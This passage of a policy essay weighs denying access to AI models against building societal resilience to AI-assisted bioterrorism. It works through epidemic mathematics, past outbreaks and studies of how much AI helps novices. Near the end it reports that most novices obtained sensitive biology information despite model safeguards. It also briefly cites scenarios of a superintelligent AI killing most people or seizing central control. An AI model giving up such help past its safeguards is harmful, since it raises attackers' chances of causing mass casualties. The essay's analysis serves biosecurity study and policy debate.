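Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations like the one that multiplies Bostrom's 1.2 billion deaths by a yearly probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. By that standard, early warning systems are easy to justify, but releasing a powerful open-weight model is much harder to justify because the developer can't take it back. They acknowledge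 that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend proceeding only cautiously.

Late in 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held this view of resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, although they expected AI to keep improving quickly. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on models behaving well or on denying access to them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defenses and say it must become central. They also announced a research organization, STABL, to study how institutions can adapt. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself.

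Neglect is also a problem for their own proposal. Resilience requires action from hospitals, schools, water companies, legislators and many others, while denial requires it from a few companies and one government. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at this kind of work and its record on resilience has been underwhelming. They conclude that it should get better at ordinary policymaking. A supporter of denial could reasonably answer that a society that has failed to prepare needs some protection while it learns.

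### Stopping the spread itself

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) argues that defenders can limit how far attacks spread, which supporters of denial usually treat as fixed. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier without giving central authorities more power. He calls this program d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive and decentralized.

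His model for biology is the 19th-century engineering that defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. He wants to do the same for air, with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and to add early detection and vaccines that people could make locally within a month. He expects cleaner air alone would stop many pandemics before they started.

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, potentially five times worse than Covid. Air filters have already reduced its spread. When a pocket air tester detects the virus, people put on masks, and they stay home if they test positive. About 60 percent of people follow these rules voluntarily, which is enough to bring R below 1, and the virus disappears within two months.

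He put rough numbers on the idea in a reply to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered germs. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that tell people at once to quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction is:

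4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease with an R of 15 would then have an R of about 0.8 and die out. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, including measles, could keep spreading.

The multiplication is right if the measures reach everybody. But if half of infections happen in homes, buses and bars that nobody has refitted, better air would cut transmission by a factor of only 1.6, and all three measures together would cut it by a factor of about 7. The disease with an R of 15 would then have an R of about 2, so it would still spread, although more slowly. Measles could also have an R above 18 in some settings, judging by the range that Delamater and colleagues cite.

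Buterin admits that many of his measures may be unrealistic on a short timeline. He was answering a scenario in which AI cures cancer and aging by 2029, and he reasonably points out that such powerful technology would also help defenders. That reply is much weaker against the threat of a terrorist who gets AI help in the next few years, while most buildings still have their old ventilation. His numbers show that a society could turn a self-propagating harm into a bounded one, but only if it did most of the work before the attack.

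Buterin also has political reasons for preferring this kind of defense. People who accept Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only universal surveillance could stop every attacker. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system of control and use it to attack. He also thinks central authorities make serious mistakes, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

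But Buterin doesn't oppose every restriction, and he is willing to consider one more drastic than anything Toner supports. If liability laws weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to slow a dangerous superintelligence. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless major international bodies approved them every week. He regards the measure as temporary because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

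### How much of resilience is prevention

These writers all favor resilience, but their proposals for biology act at very different points. The table sorts some of the proposals by whether they would stop an attack or limit its damage.

| Measure | Supporters | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Toner; Kapoor and Narayanan | Prevention |
| Tracking access to dangerous materials | Kapoor and Narayanan | Prevention |
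| Having experts test these controls for gaps | Kapoor and Narayanan | Prevention |
| Cleaning indoor air | Buterin | Mitigation (hardening) |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Toner | Mitigation (response) |
| Detecting outbreaks early | Toner; Buterin | Mitigation (response) |
| Making vaccines quickly | Toner; Buterin | Mitigation (response) |

Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for resilience on computer worms, which people defeated mostly by hardening their computers and responding to attacks. But all of their specific proposals for biology in the table are preventive, and aim to stop attackers from getting the materials. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop the attack before it starts, and neither side proposes relying only on hospitals after terrorists release a virus.

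The difference is where they would put the barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan can defend their choice consistently, because an attacker needs physical materials to make a pathogen, just as a bomb-maker needs uranium. Controls on materials also work whether the attacker learned from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

But these controls have some of the features that they dislike in restrictions on AI. DNA screening happens before any harm occurs and burdens companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong. The American rules Toner cites as an example came from an executive order, which Kapoor and Narayanan list as one way of bypassing normal governance. Screening is still much less intrusive than licensing AI models, since it affects fewer people and leaves them free to do most of what they did before. Since both sides accept some restrictions on innocent people, the objection to denial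 is mainly about how much it burdens them and how well it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI doesn't change which defenses society needs, because whatever stops existing bioterrorists will also stop those who use AI. This may be true of each attempt, but AI could increase the number of attempts, so controls that are good enough today might not be later.

Denying access could reduce the number of attempts, and the remaining attackers would still have to get past the controls on materials. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about a single chokepoint is a good argument against relying on denial alone, but not against using it as one layer among several.

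### What remains in dispute

None of these writers opposes every restriction on AI models. Toner supports short delays, Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting access might help in the short run, and Buterin wants to slow superintelligence down. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about whether to deny access indefinitely in order to stop terrorists.

Even that gap may be smaller than it looks. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want only to delay open releases by a year or two, to give defenders time to adapt, and to stop China from stealing American models. Many are at least as worried about AI taking over as about terrorists, and they expect progress to be so fast that long-term controls will hardly matter. She thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and so they seem to be calling for permanent controls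 that they don't want.

They also disagree about how much time denial can give defenders. Toner described a gap of months or years between private models and open equivalents. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought open-weight models had already caught up in cybersecurity. If the gap is that short, most of the slower defenses won't be ready in time, whichever side is right about the principle. Supporters of denial will take this as a reason for stricter controls, and opponents will take it as proof that the controls can't last.

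The effect on liberty is hard to settle with evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and beliefs about AI catastrophes are controversial. But leaving dangerous capabilities available could also reduce people's freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI, and a government would probably go much further after an engineered pandemic. Anyone who cares about liberty therefore has to compare the restrictions on AI with the restrictions people might demand after an attack.

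## What spread does to the odds and the size of a disaster

The case for denying access relies on two claims about harm that spreads: one successful attack is enough to cause a disaster, and the damage has no limit. The mathematics that epidemiologists use for natural outbreaks can test both claims, and it supports a weaker version of each.

### Why many outbreaks die out

R is an average, so it is a poor guide to how many people one person will infect. Suppose that three in four people who catch a disease infect nobody, while the fourth infects twelve. R is then 3, but if one infected traveler arrives in a new city, there is a 75 percent chance that the disease goes no further.

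Mathematicians model the early spread of a disease with a branching process, which is like a family tree in which each person has a random number of children. Each infection is like a birth, and the outbreak ends when the family line dies out. As Britton explains in *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009), the comparison works early in an epidemic because so few people have caught the disease that infected people rarely contact someone who already has it.

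Let *q* be the probability that an outbreak starting from one person dies out. If that person infects nobody, it dies out at once. If he infects one other person, it dies out only if that person's chain of infections does, which has probability *q*. If he infects two people, both chains have to die out, which has probability *q*². Weighting each possibility by how likely it is gives:

*q* = *p*₀ + *p*₁*q* + *p*₂*q*² + *p*₃*q*³ + …

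Here *p*₀ is the chance of infecting nobody, *p*₁ the chance of infecting one person, and so on. In the traveler example, *q* is about 0.76, slightly above 0.75 because all twelve chains occasionally die out. When R is above 1, the equation has two solutions, and *q* is the smaller one. When R is below 1, the only solution is 1, so every outbreak eventually dies out.

If everyone is equally infectious and only luck separates one person from another, the equation simplifies to:

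*q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*))

where e is about 2.718. With an R of 3, *q* is about 6 percent, so nearly every introduction takes off.

But many diseases spread unevenly. Epidemiologists measure this with a number *k*, which is small when a few people cause most of the infections. In a 2005 paper in Nature, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated a *k* of about 0.16 for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread to several countries in 2003. The equation then becomes:

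*q* = (1 + R(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*)

With an R of 3 and a *k* of 0.16, about 62 percent of infected people infect nobody, compared with 5 percent if everyone is equally infectious. With the same R and *k*, about 76 percent of outbreaks that start with one infected person die out.

The estimate of *k* is uncertain. Researchers calculate it from records of who infected whom, and the people at the ends of those records appear to have infected nobody. Some didn't, but investigators may have stopped looking before they found the people others infected. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* gives a median *k* of 0.87 for SARS when the calculation leaves these people out. If R were still 3, only about 36 percent of introductions would die out. Leaving all of them out surely goes too far, so the true *k* is probably between 0.87 and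 the estimate that includes them.

### One infected person or many

When several infected people arrive independently, the outbreak fails only if every one of their chains dies out. If each chain dies out with probability *q*, the chance that all *m* do is *q*ᵐ. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts, with infected people in place of attackers. Even with the unevenness estimated for SARS, the chance that every chain dies out falls from 76 percent with one introduction to about 7 percent with ten.

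Kucharski, Russell and colleagues (2020) made a similar calculation in *Early dynamics of transmission and control of COVID-19*. Nobody yet knew how unevenly the new virus spread, so they assumed it spread as unevenly as SARS or MERS, two related diseases. With transmission as it was in Wuhan in January 2020, one introduced case had a 17 to 25 percent chance of causing a large outbreak, and four or more had a chance above 50 percent. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) used two kinds of model and also found that the probability of an outbreak is moderate with few initial cases and rises quickly with their number.

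If each introduction takes off with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/*p* introductions to start an epidemic, or about four when *p* is 24 percent. Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025) point out in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* that those introductions could all happen on one day or be years apart. If *p* is 10 percent, 500 introductions on the same day would almost certainly start an epidemic that day.

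An outbreak is therefore much more likely to die out by chance if it starts with an accident than if it starts with an attack. A natural disease may enter a country with one traveler, and a laboratory accident may infect one worker, but someone who deliberately exposes a crowd could start many chains of infection at once. The claim that one success is enough is nearly right for an attack on a crowd, but it is wrong for a botched attack that infects a single person, because that outbreak would probably die out by itself if the disease spread as unevenly as SARS.

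### The ceiling on an outbreak

An outbreak that takes off gradually runs out of people to infect. Let *z* be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end. Each infected person makes an average of R contacts close enough to infect someone, so the average member of the population receives R × *z* of them. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R*z*). The people who receive none are the ones who escape, and they make up a share 1 − *z* of the population. Therefore:

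*z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*)

In an epidemic, the share of people who escape infection has to equal each person's chance of escaping it, which Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) describe as a consistency condition in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*. If nobody is immune at the start, a disease with an R of 3 infects about 94 percent of the population, and one with an R of 1.2 infects about 31 percent.

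The outbreak continues to infect many people after it starts shrinking. With an R of 3, each case infects fewer than one other person on average once two-thirds of the population has caught the disease. But many people are still infected at that point, and they infect others, which raises the total from 67 percent to 94 percent. Slowing an epidemic as it approaches its peak can therefore spare many people even if it doesn't stop it.

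The formula assumes that people mix evenly and don't change how they live. Rapallo and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in a simulation of Covid in the Italian region of Piedmont, with 4,350 simulated people who had homes, jobs and schools. They ran it 5,000 times, starting with two infected people each time. Without restrictions, almost all outbreaks were either small or large. A typical large one infected about 56 percent of the population, and the largest infected 71 percent. When they added closures and a lockdown based on those of 2020, most runs infected less than 29 percent, and there were outbreaks of every size up to 41 percent.

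So the damage from one wave of a disease has a limit, although a disease with an R of 3 would still infect 94 percent of the world's population. To kill 15 percent of the population, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation, that disease would have to kill about 16 percent of those it infected. A disease with an R of 1.2 would have to kill about 48 percent. Extinction is even harder to reach, because an R of 10 would still leave about one person in 22,000 uninfected, or several hundred thousand people worldwide. They might not survive the collapse of society, but spread alone doesn't lead to the infinite harm in Taleb and colleagues' argument.

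The formula's ceiling applies to only one wave. Several waves together could harm more people, because immunity can fade and a pathogen can evolve to get around it. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Omicron, a Covid variant that evaded much of the protection people had gained from vaccines and earlier infections.

### When R is below 1

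When R is below 1, the only solution to the final-size equation is zero, so the outbreak reaches a negligible share of a large population. One introduction leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first, which is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Britton compares two outbreaks that each begin with 1 percent of the population infected. With an R of 1.5, about 58 percent of people eventually catch the disease. With an R of 0.5, less than 1 percent of the population catches it beyond those infected at the start.

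An attacker who infected 50 people with a disease with an R of 0.5 could therefore expect about 100 cases. To get 200, he would have to infect 100 people.

*Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can occur even with an R below 1 if some people infect far more people than others do. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025), in *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, show that such outbreaks can keep going because people with many contacts tend to meet each other, so one superspreader often infects another. A disease can then persist among the people with the most contacts even though the average person would infect fewer than one other.

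Researchers simulated outbreaks in which the average person would infect 0.9 others. When they added a weak correlation, of 0.08, between a person's infectiousness and that of the people they infected, the size of a one-in-100 outbreak rose from about 100 cases to about 1,000. The researchers also estimated this correlation from records of 47 real outbreaks, covering 13 pathogens. Their estimate was above 0.1 in more than two-thirds of the outbreaks, but they warn that these aren't a representative sample.

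The threshold still holds under their result, but R has to be the average for the people the disease actually reaches, who may be much better connected than the population as a whole. A government that measured R in a random sample of its citizens could believe it was safe when it wasn't.

### The race between spread and response

The final-size equation gives the share of people a disease eventually infects, but not how long that takes. If a disease takes 50 years to infect 94 percent of people, doctors have time to develop treatments, but if it takes four months, there may not even be time to count the cases.

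At the start of an outbreak, cases double at regular intervals. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed Covid cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions. At that rate, one case becomes about 1,000 in 30 days, after ten doublings, and about a million in 60 days. If cases doubled every six days instead, there would be only about 1,000 after 60 days.

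The doubling time depends on R and on the generation time, which is the average time between one person's infection and the infections he causes. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004), the approximate formula is:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation time ÷ (R − 1)

If two diseases both have an R of 3, cases of one with a generation time of three days double about every day, while cases of one with a generation time of three years double about every year. Both would eventually infect the same share of the population, but defenders would have hundreds of times longer to stop the slower one.

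Defenders also lose time because they see the outbreak as it was some days ago. A newly infected person takes several days to develop symptoms and often several more to reach a hospital and get a test result. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of Covid restrictions typically didn't appear in the figures for at least nine days, long enough for daily confirmed cases to grow eightfold. A government that tried a mild measure first would face that growth before it learned that the measure had failed.

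Faster measurement can greatly reduce spread. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a government that adjusts its restrictions according to the number of cases. When test results took two days instead of 14 to reach the government, total cases were 80 percent lower and restrictions were slightly lighter on average.

A late response is also worse because some measures stop working when there are too many cases. Thompson and colleagues observe that tracing every patient's contacts may contain an outbreak while there are few patients, but becomes infeasible once the tracers run out of staff or tests. How well masks and limits on large gatherings work depends less on the number of cases, but these measures burden nearly everyone, including people who would never have caught the disease.

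Whether isolating the sick can stop an outbreak depends on when people become infectious. Fraser and colleagues show that even perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms works only if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other before symptoms appear. Pellis and colleagues illustrate this with two diseases. The first has an R of 4, but people infect others only after they fall ill, so staying home when sick can provide the 75 percent cut in transmission needed to stop it. The second has an R of only 2 but is harder to control, because people pass it on mostly before they feel ill, and stopping it may require quarantining large numbers of apparently healthy people.

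### How hardening changes R

Defenders can avoid much of the race by protecting people or computers before an attack. Suppose that a share *c* of the population is completely immune, and that infected people meet immune and vulnerable people at random. A share *c* of their infectious contacts then has no effect, so each case infects R(1 − *c*) others instead of R. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which requires:

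*c* > 1 − 1/R

To stop a disease with an R of 3, defenders have to protect more than two-thirds of the population. With an R of 15, they have to protect more than 93 percent. If the protection works only 80 percent of the time, it has to reach 83 percent of people to stop the disease with an R of 3, and it could not stop the one with an R of 15 even if everybody received it.

Hardening that falls short of the threshold is still useful. The table gives the results of the formulas for several values of R.

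| R | One introduction dies out, if all are equally infectious | One introduction dies out, with SARS-like unevenness | Share infected if the outbreak takes off | Share to protect to stop spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | Close to 0% | None |
| 1.2 | 69% | 95% | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 90% | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 76% | 94% | 67% |

If cleaner air reduced R from 3 to 1.2, the disease could still cause an epidemic, but it would infect a third as many people. By Fraser and colleagues' formula, the epidemic would also take ten times as long to double, which might allow enough time to make a vaccine. A single introduction would be more likely to die out, but an attacker could offset this by infecting more people directly. If the disease spread as unevenly from person to person as SARS did, ten introductions would still have about a 39 percent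 chance of starting an epidemic. The damage stays roughly in proportion to the number of people the attacker infects directly only if R falls below 1.

The threshold of 1 − 1/R assumes that defenders choose which people or machines to protect at random. If some have far more connections than others, that choice makes a large difference.

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, tested this on computer networks. They set up an isolated network, ran versions of WannaCry, a worm that infected more than 300,000 devices in 2017, and recorded how they spread. Standard epidemic models fitted the recordings poorly because infected machines often went quiet before becoming active again, so the researchers added a dormant state to their model.

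They then simulated the worm on six maps of the connections between computers at a large retail company. Each map covered a different type of traffic, and the maps ranged from about 1,900 to 620,000 machines. Every simulation began with one randomly chosen infected machine, and they averaged the results over 500 runs. They compared ten defenses, including securing individual machines, blocking connections, isolating clusters of machines from each other, and splitting a busy machine's work between two machines.

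On one map of about 61,000 machines, a strong attack infected 97 percent when there was no defense. Securing the 50 most connected machines, or 0.08 percent of the total, reduced that to 1 percent. On two larger maps, the best defenses reduced infections to 11 percent. Securing machines at random did little, because most had few connections and the worm could easily spread around them.

Even so, the worm did not always fall below the threshold for spreading. The researchers calculated an "effective strength" for each attack, which, like R, has a threshold of 1. Securing the best-connected machines cut it by a factor of 20, which brought it close to 1 on the two smallest maps but left it well above 1 on the larger ones. The defense worked on the larger maps mostly because it broke the network into pieces, and the worm could infect one piece without reaching the others. Hardening can therefore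 limit the damage even when R is above 1 inside each piece.

The simulations favored defenders in some ways. They treated a secured machine as immune to the worm, whereas a real attacker might know of a flaw unknown to its owner. They also covered only one company, which had a map of its own network. No government has such a map of who meets whom, and it can't split a person with many contacts, such as a nurse, into two people with fewer contacts each.

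The lesson about targeting probably applies to diseases too. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel simulated a vaccination campaign that reached the least infectious people first. Real campaigns often do this because the people most likely to spread a disease may have trouble getting health care. When superspreaders tended to infect other superspreaders, R barely fell for much of the campaign, then dropped sharply once the superspreaders were vaccinated. A country could therefore vaccinate most of its people with little effect on R.

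### Three properties in one word

"Self-propagating" suggests a single property, but the argument for denying access because a harm spreads requires three:

- R is above 1 against the defenses that exist when the attack happens.
- The harm grows faster than defenders can respond.
- Each victim suffers severe harm that nobody can undo.

If R is below 1, one success can't grow into a catastrophe, and more damage requires more attacks. If defenders can respond faster than the harm grows, they can stop it while there are still few victims. If the harm is mild or reversible, people can recover and prepare for the next attack, even if this one reaches nearly everybody. A cold spreads with R above 1 and faster than defenders can respond, but people recover from it. The same is true of a worm that wipes computers, as long as all the owners have good backups and nobody's life depends on the computers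 while they are down.

Slow growth helps only if there is a response. HIV spreads much more slowly than influenza, but for years doctors had no drugs that could reduce its transmission, and it killed millions of people.

Severity can work against the other two properties. Thompson and colleagues note that severe or distinctive symptoms make cases easier to find, and that people are more willing to follow public health measures when they fear a disease. A deadly outbreak may therefore prompt a faster and stronger response than a mild one with the same initial R. This advantage largely disappears if people infect others long before they fall ill, as happens with HIV.

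An attack that lacks one of the three properties might still justify denying access, but for a reason other than spread. An easily made bomb that could destroy a city would be an example. A threat that has all three properties may also lose some of them. Cleaner air or faster vaccines can remove the first or second, and a pathogen can regain them by evolving to spread more easily. A restriction that makes sense under today's defenses may therefore be unnecessary in ten years, and may later become necessary again.

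Nobody can measure R for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, which is the hardest part of applying the test. Even for Covid, which was already spreading, early estimates ranged from 1.4 to 6.49, according to Pellis and colleagues. Many of the studies had little data, and their results depended heavily on the assumptions in each model. Defenders would have to protect 29 percent of the population if R were 1.4, but 85 percent if it were 6.49.

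## Pathogens and how far an outbreak can be contained

The best evidence about how a deadly new germ might spread comes from natural outbreaks. SARS, Ebola and Covid each started with an R above 1 and caused deaths, but they differed in whether they spread faster than people could respond.

| Outbreak | Recorded cases | Recorded deaths | First known case to international alarm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
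| SARS, 2002–2003 | 8,096 | 774 | About 4 months | Contained |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2013–2016 | About 28,600 | About 11,300 | About 8 months | Contained |
| Covid, from 2019 | More than 770 million | More than 7 million | Under 2 months | Spread worldwide |

These counts are from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the true toll of Covid was much higher. The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The alarm in the table is the WHO's global alert for SARS and its declaration of an international emergency for the other two. The WHO raised it fastest for Covid, the one disease the world failed to contain, so a late alarm can't explain the difference in outcome.

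### Why SARS and Ebola stopped

SARS began in southern China in November 2002. In February 2003 an infected doctor spent a night at a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least a dozen people, who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. There was no vaccine and no drug that clearly worked.

But SARS patients were most infectious about ten days after they fell ill, when many were already in hospital. Once hospitals could recognize the disease, they could isolate patients in time to prevent most transmission. Until then, hospitals had helped to spread it, and about a fifth of recorded patients were health workers. The last known chain of infection ended in July 2003. Laboratory accidents in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing later caused new infections, but only the one in Beijing led to further spread, and that outbreak ended after nine cases.

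Ebola spread more slowly in the West African epidemic than Covid did, with each patient infecting about two others and cases doubling every two to four weeks. People catch it mainly through contact with the body fluids of someone who is already ill or has died. Responders therefore had much more time, but they still lost control. The disease circulated in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014, and the WHO did not declare an emergency until August. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have as many as 1.4 million cases by late January 2015 if nobody did more.

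Governments and aid groups then added treatment beds, traced contacts and persuaded families to let trained teams bury the dead. The final number of cases was about 2 percent of the CDC's worst-case projection. A vaccine trial in Guinea succeeded in 2015, after the outbreak had peaked.

Nigeria responded much earlier. When an infected traveler collapsed at an airport in Lagos in July 2014, health workers traced nearly 900 contacts in and beyond a city of more than ten million people. The same virus was out of control in Liberia that summer, but Nigeria's outbreak ended with 20 cases and 8 deaths.

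### Why Covid got away

Covid killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than SARS did, and its early reproduction number (R) was similar, but it was harder to stop because people passed it on before they felt ill. Xi He, Eric Lau and colleagues estimated in Nature Medicine in 2020 that about 44 percent of transmission happened before symptoms appeared.

Isolating the sick was therefore not enough. If R is 3 and 44 percent of transmission happens before symptoms, each person infects about 1.3 others before feeling ill. Under Fraser and colleagues' rule, that number must be below one for isolation to contain an outbreak.

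Some places contained Covid anyway. New Zealand closed its border, locked down and ended its first outbreak by June 2020. Taiwan, with more than 23 million people, recorded fewer than ten Covid deaths that year. Both relied on border controls that most countries were unwilling or unable to copy, and both stopped trying to eliminate the virus once more contagious variants arrived. But most adults were vaccinated by the time Covid spread widely there, so the delay saved many lives.

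A disease could combine the worst features of these outbreaks. Suppose one spread like Covid, infected 94 percent of the world in a single unchecked wave, and killed about 10 percent of those infected, as SARS did. More than 700 million people would die. That is below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization but far more than any war has killed.

An attack could also begin in several places at once. The containment of SARS and Ebola is therefore good evidence that a response can stop a spreading disease, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a deliberate outbreak.

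### Finding an outbreak early

At Covid's early doubling time of about three days, a government that notices an outbreak one week sooner faces a fifth as many cases. Doctors usually notice a new disease because several patients have the same unusual illness. This method works badly when symptoms take a long time to appear. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, decades after HIV had begun to spread among people.

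The CDC has tested volunteers arriving at US airports since 2021. Wegrzyn and colleagues (2022) reported that the program found one Omicron subvariant seven days before anyone else in the country reported it, and another 43 days before. But the program was testing for new variants of a known virus.

To find an unknown germ, researchers can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage and look for sequences that keep becoming more common. This produces an enormous amount of data. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that AI models can sort through surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. This helps defenders detect an outbreak, but it doesn't help them act on the warning. Governments were warned about Covid in January 2020, and most did little until March.

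### Masks and cleaner air

Protective equipment and clean air work against almost any airborne germ, including new ones. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95 percent of fine particles in a standard test, and reusable respirators can protect better. But in early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year.

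Getting people to wear masks is also difficult. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a trial with more than 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free masks and regular encouragement raised proper mask use from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. Most people in the villages that received masks still didn't wear them properly, so the result is better evidence of the campaign's effect than of how well a good mask protects its wearer.

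The evidence that cleaning indoor air prevents infections is mixed. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms in one Italian region and found that mechanical ventilation cut students' risk of catching Covid by at least 74 percent, which is close to the factor of 4 in Buterin's calculation. But schools did not get ventilation at random, so classrooms with and without it may have differed in other ways. A randomized trial of germicidal lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found a small drop in respiratory infections, but on the trial's main measure the drop could have been due to chance. The lamps were only in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere.

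For now, too few rooms have cleaner air to turn a disease like Covid into a bounded harm.

### Vaccines within 100 days

After Covid, the G7 governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first widely tested Covid vaccine was authorized 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Using a model, Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 8 million more deaths by the end of 2021 if countries had met the 100-day goal.

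Meeting the goal would help a great deal, but it would still be too slow for the fastest diseases. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that Omicron infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced. He expects an attack that began in several places to spread even faster.

If a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive and cases double every three days, there is time for 33 doublings, enough to turn one case into more than 8 billion. No one would be left to infect by the time the vaccine arrived. If masks, ventilation and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become only 32 over the same period. A fast vaccine is therefore much more useful to a society that can already slow the disease.

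The 100-day goal also depends on scientists knowing how to make a vaccine against that kind of virus. They had studied coronaviruses for years before Covid, whereas decades of work on HIV have not produced a licensed vaccine. The United States has also cut some of its preparations. In August 2025, its health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached people first during Covid.

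### Esvelt's plan

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) combined prevention with mitigation. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. If he is right, an attack is very likely at some point, and neither laws nor vaccines alone would be enough.

His plan has three parts:

- **Delay.** Governments would agree not to search for viruses that could cause pandemics, on the model of the treaty against nuclear tests. Laboratories doing dangerous work would carry insurance against a catastrophe, and every company selling synthetic DNA would screen its orders.
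- **Detect.** Countries would sequence samples from sewage and travelers to catch anything that was spreading exponentially, whether or not anybody had seen it before.
- **Defend.** Essential workers would have reliable respirators, and public buildings would have germicidal lights. The aim would be to eliminate the virus while people still had food, water, power, police and health care.

The respirators matter because a pandemic can kill people who never catch the disease. If a virus killed a third of those it infected, the people who run power stations and deliver food might reasonably stay home, and cities would soon run short of power and food. If a country had 50 million essential workers and a good respirator cost $100, equipping them all would cost $5 billion, a tiny fraction of what Covid cost the United States.

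Esvelt treats delay as a way to gain time to build the other two parts, much as Toner does with her adaptation buffer. But he would mostly restrict research into dangerous viruses, while the dispute about AI is over restricting models. Scientists can't withdraw information about a virus after they publish it, and a model can't repeat information it was never given.

Delay is the hardest part to carry out. Some virologists believe finding dangerous viruses first helps them prepare vaccines, and a treaty would bind only the countries that signed and obeyed it. Defensive measures don't need a treaty, because one country can buy respirators and clean its air whatever the others do. They would also help against influenza.

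### How much AI helps a novice

The case for denying access to AI depends on AI making attacks with pathogens easier. The evidence that it does is strong for work at a computer and much weaker for work in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and design problems. Some could use several leading AI models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite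 the models' safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely, which overstates the effect unless success is rare. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise the success rate to slightly more than half.

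A good plan is only useful to someone who can carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and switched off the models' safety filters for biology.

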